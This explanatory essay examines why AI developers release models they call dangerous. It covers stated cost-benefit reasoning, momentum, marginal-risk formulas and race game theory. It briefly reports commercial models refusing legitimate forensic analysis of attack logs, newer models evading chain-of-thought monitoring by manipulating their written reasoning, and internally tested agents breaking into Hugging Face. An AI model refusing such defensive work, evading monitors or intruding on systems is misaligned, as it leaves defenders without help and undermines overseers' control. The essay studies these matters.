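# Why AI developers release risky capabilities: cost-benefit reasoning, professional identity and momentum

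## What decision is being explained, and what are the rival explanations?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build large AI models and sell access to them. Before a launch, they test what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and publish the results in a document called a system card. Developers sometimes describe a model as dangerous in its system card and put it on sale the same day. They usually defend the decision by weighing benefits against harms. Critics and some people inside the companies attribute it instead to money, the developers' self-image, the pace of rivals, or impatience.

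The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a clear example of such a release. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", because they could make cyberattacks easier and help with dangerous biology. The same page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

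Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives more specific warnings. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The task was benign, but Anthropic considered the result its strongest sign that the model might replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. The company concluded that the catastrophic risk from such weapons was low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain. It added that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model,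 for example by stealing it.

A company can consistently believe that a model is dangerous and that the product is safe enough with safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way round these safeguards and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. An explanation of the release has to account for how people at Anthropic came to think the safeguards were sufficient, and why they launched when they did. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had prioritised the breadth of its classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly", so it accepted a more irritating product to launch earlier.

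Anthropic has since done much the same. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, and released the model to the public. Fable 5.2 followed in November at a lower price of $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

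### The stages at which someone can say no

Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model, and it comes in degrees. Before release, the developer decides whether to train the model and whether to let its own staff use it.

**Training.** A company's leaders decide whether to start training a model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the files of numbers that make it up) and denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week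 delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as willing to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the announcement as a pause in general release, which is a different decision from a delay in training. A company can stop a training run at any point, but the weights can be stolen once they exist.

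**Internal use.** Staff work with a model before any customer does, often for weeks, and customers have no say at this stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before internal deployment. In the report, the company argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a model or tries to deploy one internally. Managers can withdraw a model from staff in minutes, but tracing and undoing the work it has already done is harder.

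Under **limited access**, the developer picks the users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It then offered them Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and said it would widen the group in consultation with the US government. The developer can close an account, and a short list of known users makes misuse easier to trace.

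**General release** makes the model available to any customer. Anthropic and OpenAI both work from safety frameworks, published rules that link what a model can do to the precautions it requires. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's risk analysis. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and, as OpenAI describes it, recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee, which OpenAI (2025) dates to May 2024, oversees them. When the company introduced the framework in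 2023, KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* reported that the board could reverse the leadership's decisions.

Outsiders mostly advise, though governments can do more. METR (2026), which tests AI models, gave Anthropic its observations on Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement on September 23, almost seven weeks before the launch. Constantin (2026) reported on June 10, 2026 that Anthropic had asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments. Two days after that report, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. Anthropic later restored both models. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on servers under its control, even after a general release.

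**Open weights.** A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual objections, which are that the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies and has less power to intervene or revoke access. In practice the step is permanent. The paper also distinguishes availability from access, because a downloadable file is of little use to someone who cannot run it. The graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, while small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. The danger of an open release therefore depends partly on hardware prices, and the developer cannot control how fast they fall.

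### Five candidate explanations

*Stated cost-benefit reasoning* is the argument, made publicly or on record, that a release does the world more good than harm compared with not releasing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applies a version of this argument to Anthropic as a whole, saying that many actors can build powerful AI, that the size of the risk depends on how they build it, and that a careful company can move the others towards better practice. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. If this kind of reasoning drives release decisions, they should change with the evidence. A bad test result should delay a launch, a developer well ahead of its rivals should feel free to wait, and its staff should judge rival models by the same standard as their own.

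Releases also bring in revenue, attract investors and raise the value of employees' shares. *Private calculation* means weighing such gains and losses to the firm or its staff, openly or not. Safety warnings can also serve commercial ends. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions observers who see Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. If private calculation explains releases, launch dates should follow funding rounds, big contracts and competitors' announcements, and firms should show restraint where it costs them little. Restraint may even be profitable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on news of the delay, so a pause is weak evidence against a financial motive.

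*Professional identity* is a person's sense of what someone in their role does. A builder builds and ships, much as a surgeon operates. Amodei's essay can also be read this way. It opens with a biologist who joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up cures, then faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" and decided to build carefully. The passage describes a kind of person as well as a line of reasoning. If identity explains the decision to release, colleagues with the same evidence but different jobs should disagree in a direction that their jobs predict. People should also keep favoring release when one of their reasons fails, and replace that reason with another.

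A release has *momentum* when it tends to go ahead because of earlier commitments and rivals' pace, without anyone reassessing its merits. By the last week before a launch, engineers have reserved computing capacity, early customers have written testimonials and the sales team has made promises. In April, Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer Mythos-level capabilities to all its users once safeguards allowed, and in the June announcement it was already telling customers about more capable models in the coming months. If momentum explains a release, refusals should become rarer as the launch approaches, and objections should change the safeguards or the price more often than the date. Participants might also be unable to name the meeting at which the company decided.

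*Action bias* is a preference for acting over waiting, even when waiting has the better expected result. It can look like momentum from outside, but it doesn't require a prior commitment or a competitor. Strong evidence of it would be a developer turning down a short delay with little downside that could settle an important doubt, when no competitor is close behind. The Fable 5 announcement gives a smaller example. Anthropic was unsure whether it had the capacity to serve its subscribers, but included the model in their plans for two weeks anyway, explaining that it would "rather give access sooner than later". This example is limited, as evidence for action bias typically is, because the decision concerned server capacity rather than danger and also made commercial sense.

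### Causes, organisations and justifications

A company usually publishes its reasons for a release alongside the release itself. Those reasons may have caused the decision, or somebody may have written them after the decision was made. One test is whether the company would have delayed the launch if its test results had been worse. A reason supplied afterwards can still be a good one, and the person supplying it may sincerely believe it. This can happen through *motivated reasoning*, in which people reach a conclusion they want by weighing evidence unevenly while feeling impartial. Sincerity is therefore weak evidence that a reason caused the decision.

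"OpenAI decided" is shorthand for a procedure in which one group recommends, another approves and a third oversees. Each group may act sensibly and still contribute to a result that none of their members would have chosen alone. For example, the advisers may assume that the leadership will add a margin of caution, while the leadership assumes that the advisers have already included one. Identity and action bias are traits of individuals, whereas momentum comes mostly from an organisation's schedules, its contracts and the order in which it asks questions. Individuals and the organisation influence each other through hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its reputation for some responsible practice, and a company that attracts people with a particular view of the work will tend to hear that view in its meetings.

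Explaining a release is also different from justifying it. A launch motivated by vanity might save thousands of lives by helping defenders repair software before criminals attack it, and a launch based on an honest, careful calculation might end in disaster. Arguments about AI companies often mistakenly treat a financial motive as proof that a release was wrong, or a good outcome as proof that the developer's stated reasons were the real ones.

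### Several explanations at one meeting

Developers' rules leave a good deal to judgement, which makes the explanations harder to separate. Anthropic called its finding that Fable 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards at length, goes further in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describing marginal assessments under Anthropic's policy as "a function of vibes" while granting that most of the resulting decisions are good. One of Mowshowitz's complaints concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In June, Anthropic relied partly on seeing no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. By November, after the company had updated that threshold, METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, and Anthropic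 still found that its new model did not cross the threshold. Evidence is thin across the field. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, warned that policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks with little scientific evidence, and developers are in the same position.

A hypothetical company is five days from a planned launch. Everyone at the meeting accepts that the release will do 100 units of good and that a serious failure of the safeguards would do 2,000 units of harm. The release therefore breaks even at a 5% chance of failure, since 5% of 2,000 is 100. Testers have attacked the safeguards for three weeks without success.

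The head of research has shipped six models without a catastrophe and sees shipping as her job. She puts the chance of failure at 3%, which makes the expected harm 60 units and leaves the release 40 units ahead. The head of safeguards has spent his career breaking into systems that other people called secure. He notes that real attackers will have months and puts the chance at 8%, so the expected harm is 160 units and the release comes out 60 units behind. Both do the arithmetic correctly and believe their estimates, but the answer depends on the chance of failure, which each has judged from their own career.

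The product manager then points out that a rival will probably launch something similar, so half of the harm would happen anyway. That reduces the harm from 160 to 80 and puts the release 20 units ahead, even on the pessimistic estimate. Nobody mentions that the rival's customers would also get half of the benefits. With both sides halved, the benefit is 50 and the harm is 80, so the release is 30 units behind. This is a mild form of motivated reasoning, in which people adjust only one side of the calculation because it helps their case.

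The minutes leave out other things that happen at the meeting. Someone mentions that a funding round closes at the end of the month. The head of safeguards proposes three more weeks of testing, which might well settle whether 3% or 8% is the better estimate. His colleagues find the idea deflating and move on without working out what the company would lose by waiting. Because customers already have the launch date, the chair asks whether anyone has a reason to stop, which puts the burden of proof on the person with doubts. The launch goes ahead, and the minutes accurately report the head of research's calculation that the benefits outweigh the risks.

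All five explanations are true of this meeting, but they may not have mattered equally. The company might have waited if the chair had been different or no date had been announced. It might have launched even without the funding round, in which case money made no difference to the decision. An observer could not tell from the minutes alone which explanations mattered most.

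## What reasons do developers give for releasing?

Developers usually defend a risky release with several arguments, which do not all support the same decision. Some, if sound, justify selling the model to anyone, while others justify only building it or giving a few hundred security engineers access to it.

### Benefits to users and limits on risk

In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s. They write that electric pumps and lights saved labour at once, but that the deeper gains came from uses people found after they had power at home. They expect the same of AI, and want everyone to have as much AI as they need. Their argument assumes that a capable model does people a great deal of good, and that people get most of that good by using the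 model themselves. If both assumptions hold, people miss out on some of that good every month a developer withholds the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the largest humanitarian gains to come from medicine. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* predicts many more drug candidates, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. This is a good reason to give a model to pharmaceutical researchers, but a weaker reason to sell it to the general public. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and Amodei warns that AI will overload regulators unless governments reform the process. If the regulatory backlog is what delays drugs, patients lose little when a candidate joins it a month later.

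OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a limit on risk. The company does not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the higher level, Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets capability thresholds at which the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. Under rules like these, the size of a model's benefits does not affect whether its risk is acceptable.

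OpenAI applied its rule in September 2026 to Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, then judged that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers and account monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Paying customers would get the rest of the model within days of its debut, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra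 debuts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement doesn't estimate the remaining risk, so readers cannot tell how close Astra came to the limit.

### A place at the frontier

Three days after Astra's debut, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explained why OpenAI builds such models. Around 2017, its researchers concluded that AI improves mainly with computing power. They sought far more of it than they had planned because they believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work) affects the world. Pachocki also says that safety methods have tended to come out of work on capability. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. This became possible only after OpenAI had built models that reason in writing. If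 safety research needs the best models, and those who build them gain influence, a careful company should build them.

Other companies began with similar reasoning. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI, so each group started a competing company to put the technology in better hands.

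This is an argument for building a model, which a company could do without selling it. To justify a release, the developer needs a further premise, such as that frontier research costs too much to pay for without customers. Pachocki does not state that premise. It may well be true, but it concerns the company's finances, and adding it brings the public argument close to the company's private calculation.

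Pachocki also reports a problem for the safety half of the argument. The progress that made chain-of-thought monitoring possible is now making it less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but he warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

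### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, but by early 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that if progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning how people use and misuse the current one, while society gets time to adapt. It therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

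The conclusion holds only if developers can recover from the current system's failures, and if those failures are similar enough to the next system's for developers to learn from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, made this point in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argued that being able to predict a drastic change does not make it safe, and OpenAI itself expects a change larger than everything since the 1500s. OpenAI concedes part of this, accepting that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release technologies the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself.

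An episode in 2026 supports a modest version of the argument. OpenAI gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks, and they saw failures that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on them, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, the company's name for gradual release. The episode is good evidence for starting small, but much weaker evidence for opening a model to millions of customers, because it involved only limited internal use that the company could stop for everyone at once.

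OpenAI's critics also dispute the history behind the argument. The company presents its initial refusal to publish GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a result of its earlier belief in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting that history (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with the largest version coming 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). That looks much like the company's current practice of gradual deployment, only slower.

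### A head start for defenders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cited the incident the following month to argue that organisations must repair their software before criminals have similar tools. In *The Defender's Window*, he describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies joined OpenAI in an open letter with the same message, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months.

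Some developers argue that attackers will soon have capable models whatever any one company does, and that defenders should get them first because the same models can find and fix the flaws attackers would use. Anthropic acted on this reasoning with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as with the previous model.

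That result is strong evidence for limited access. Whether it supports general release depends on who the defenders are. A developer can identify Mozilla or a large bank as a partner, but it may overlook a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software. The more defensive work such people do, the more of it goes unsupported when only a few partners have access.

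### Spreading power and scrutiny through open weights

Altman and Pachocki argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile and that open ecosystems are one remedy. Advocates of open weights go further. They say developers should publish their models' weights because AI is safer when many people control it, and outsiders can fully inspect and adapt a model only if they have its weights. OpenAI itself published the weights of two gpt-oss models in 2025, after testing what a malicious user could do by training them further. The larger model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

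Meta's case for its Llama models is also commercial. Commey summarises it as an appeal to businesses that want to customise a model, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. Meta said Llama 3.1 405B cost about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that wide adoption would benefit Meta too. The Chinese government argued publicly for openness in its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, calling for open-source communities across borders and help for developing countries. Commey treats the releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 as examples of that policy. The companies may also have had business reasons like Meta's.

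Hardware limits how widely such a release spreads power. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so in practice only organisations that have a data centre, or can afford to rent one, can use the release.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best concrete case for open weights. Investigators wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much GLM 5.2 contributed. The incident shows that defenders benefit from having a capable open model, but they already had one, so it is less clear that they needed a developer to publish a stronger and more dangerous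 model.

### The claim that a rival will release it anyway

Every open release makes it easier for other developers to argue that withholding a capability is pointless. If attackers will soon get it from someone else, holding back prevents little harm. In the action plan announced in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier hacking capability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American labs for long. Brockman estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind in this field.

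This is the marginal-risk argument, and a short formula expresses it:

net value = B − (1 − q)pL

B is the benefit of the release, p the chance that it causes serious harm, L the size of that harm, and q the chance that a rival releases the same capability anyway. The product pL is the expected harm, and multiplying it by (1 − q) removes the part that would have happened without this release.

Suppose B = 1, p = 0.02 and L = 100, so the expected harm is 2. If no rival would follow, q = 0 and the value of releasing is 1 − 2 = −1. At q = 0.8, only a fifth of the harm counts, and the value is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The release breaks even at q = 0.5, so the decision depends on what the developer believes about other companies, even though the model is equally dangerous in every case.

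The formula discounts only the harm, as the product manager did in the hypothetical meeting. If a rival's customers would get the same benefit, the value becomes (1 − q)(B − pL), which is not positive for any q with these numbers.

| Chance that a rival releases anyway (q) | Only the harm discounted | Harm and benefit both discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
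| 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

A developer can defend the more favourable column if attackers would find a substitute and ordinary users would not. Criminals can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, while a hospital has to obey the law and stay within its budget. In an intermediate case, where rivals would cause 80% of the harm anyway, the release in this example is worthwhile as long as they would supply less than 60% of the benefit.

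Timing complicates q further, since a rival may follow in five months rather than at once. Two analysts who agree on that delay could still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about when the harm would occur. If the harm would be spread evenly over two years, 19 of the 24 months fall after the rival's launch, so q is effectively about 0.8. If most attacks come in the first weeks, before software companies have fixed the flaws, nearly all the harm comes before the rival's launch and q is close to zero.

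Outsiders can rarely check a developer's estimate of q. The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose July 2026 findings Commey reports. In cybersecurity, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. Attackers may also find the substitutes cheap. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the 2025 figures come from internal tests without a public breakdown by model, and the gap between two release dates doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to obtain a model and use it well. The estimate also depends on what rivals are about to launch, which they keep secret. In the example, a company releases if it puts q at 0.6 but not if it puts q at 0.4, and no published measurement is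 precise enough to prove either estimate wrong. This leaves ample room for motivated reasoning, because a company with a product to sell gains from the higher estimate.

### Two models of who gains from a delay

Two papers from 2026 replace the single q with more detailed assumptions about attackers and defenders. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders who lack access to a restricted model each look for a substitute. Each group finds one at its own constant rate of λ a year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release adds only the model's usefulness to the group multiplied by that chance, because the group might have found a substitute anyway.

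In Commey's illustrative example, attackers find substitutes at a yearly rate of 0.95 and defenders at 0.70. After one year of restriction, attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, release therefore helps defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release helps attackers about 3.7 times as much as defenders. In both cases, amateur criminals gain almost the full capability from a public release because they could hardly find a substitute themselves. A developer's claim that attackers will get the technology anyway may therefore be true of foreign intelligence agencies but not of amateurs.

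The same mathematics applies to a head start for defenders, which works only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defenders-first period followed by open release in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Commey also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, which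 rules out a single leak that gives every group access at once. Commey considers the most consequential structural assumption to be that open release brings larger benefits than controlled access from the start. The expected harm from a catastrophe is also an input, so the model cannot be used to settle a dispute about how likely one is.

Landolt and colleagues study the order of access as a game with three players. A company chooses how long to reserve a new model for defenders. A defender and an attacker then race, in weekly rounds, over the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and write working attack code, or to work backwards from the patch. Because the attacker's route is shorter, giving both sides a better model helps the defender little. As the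 shared model advanced from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. For the release of Mythos Preview, the best policy was to give defenders exclusive access for about 168 days, which brought the frequency back to 0.27.

Some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations, so that result is fairly robust within the model. The figure of 168 days is much less secure. It assumes two flaws, and with one flaw the best period is half as long. It also depends on the cost of delay to the company, which the researchers could not find in public data and set themselves. They took their figures for the models' abilities from five experts simulated with GPT-5.1. They also left out competition between developers, so the attacker stays one generation behind however long the head start lasts. Open-weight models are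 four to seven months behind, so real attackers might catch up before the 168 days were over.

The actual interval between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5 was only about two months. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 had classifiers, so attackers did not get the same access defenders had. If the classifiers keep blocking attackers, the defenders' head start continues after the launch.

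The two papers differ on whether to stage a release. In Landolt and colleagues' model, giving defenders a head start is usually better, whereas in Commey's comparison, immediate open release with safeguards won more often than giving defenders access first. Neither paper predicts that companies will choose what is best for society. Commey points out that a company may restrict an AI model to protect its subscription revenue, or publish one to undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

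### Risks to people who never agreed

Häggström objects to this kind of calculation altogether. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk. On this view, even if the benefits exceed the expected harm, the company has no right to impose the risk on people who have not accepted it.

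Häggström also warns against applying an acceptable level of risk to each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be just under one half. A company that applies the formula separately to each launch can approve every one and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have approved.

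The best reply to the objection about consent is that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would give each person a veto, and no dam, vaccine programme or power grid could go ahead. Withholding also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients who might have lived with an earlier cure. Häggström accepts the point about vetoes and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He finds that neither condition is met at present. The reply doesn't answer this narrower demand, because societies do let elected governments decide about dams and vaccines. Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models would partly meet the demand, but only where it is law.

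A developer might still answer that when q is close to 1, it imposes hardly any risk, because people would face the danger anyway. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely motives of AI companies but denies that it excuses them. He compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if they both do it. Each company that relies on a high q uses its rivals' behaviour to justify its releases, and its rivals use those releases to justify their own.

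## Can rational competition explain a release that everyone thinks is risky?

Two companies can both release models and wish that neither had, even if neither miscalculated. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, describes several ways this can happen. These differ in what would get the companies to stop.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

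Suppose two firms have each built a dangerous model, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it. If both hold back, each earns 4 from its older products. If one releases alone, it earns 7 and its rival earns 1. If both release, they split the market and earn 4 each. A release might also cause a disaster that hurts both firms. One release costs each firm 2 in expected damage, and a second adds only 1, because the first has already created most of the danger.

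A firm that releases alone therefore gets 7 − 2 = 5, and its rival gets 1 − 2 = −1. If both release, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. The table shows one firm's payoffs in this case and in a more dangerous one, where a single release reduces each firm's payoff by 4 instead of 2.

| The firm's choice | Mild danger, rival holds back | Mild danger, rival releases | Grave danger, rival holds back | Grave danger, rival releases |
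|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −1 | 4 | −3 |
| Release | 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

When the danger is mild, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing whatever its rival does, so both release and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. When the danger is grave, they face an assurance game. A firm that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since it gets 4 rather than 3. If it expects its rival to release, it should release too, since it gets −1 rather than −3. Both firms prefer mutual restraint and neither would cheat on it, but they can still end up releasing because neither trusts the other. With these numbers, a firm should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. A firm that is 60% sure can expect 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from releasing.

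The difference between the games matters when a company says it would slow down if others did. In the prisoner's dilemma this is false, because a company that learned its rival was holding back would release and get 5. It might sincerely campaign for a law that binds both, since 4 is better than 1, but it would gain by breaking the law if nobody enforced it. In the assurance game the claim is true, and reliable information that its rival is holding back is enough for the company to hold back too. A company in either game can truthfully say that it cannot slow down because others won't, so that statement doesn't show which game it is in.

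In 2026, it was common to hear both that AI development might need to slow down and that competition made this difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the company's position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). The US Treasury responded that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

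These statements fit either game. A company's behaviour is more informative, especially after it sees that its rivals have slowed. When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step. Firms in an assurance game would behave this way, but a delay of a few weeks may also be short enough for a firm in a prisoner's dilemma to accept for the sake of its reputation.

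*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that a race between states to build it is an assurance game, or "trust dilemma". If one state committed to cooperate on condition that the other did, the other would have a reason to commit too. The paper concedes that no realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. The argument therefore depends on both sides believing that the danger is grave. The games in the table also differ only in the expected damage from a single release, and firms can disagree about that.

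### The most reckless developer and the number of rivals

If one firm thinks the danger is mild and the other thinks it is grave, the cautious firm can predict that its rival will release, so it releases too. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a similar result for any number of developers. In its model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the loosest developer crosses an unknown danger point. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the developers end up with equally loose restrictions. The developer that most wants to win determines how much restraint they can sustain.

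The amount of risk depends on how much a small advantage matters. Suppose two developers compete, and each values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If a product 10% stronger than its rival wins 57% of the time, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If it wins 95% of the time, the chance is 42%. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, meaning the safest set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a developer that tightened its restrictions alone would lose ground without preventing a catastrophe.

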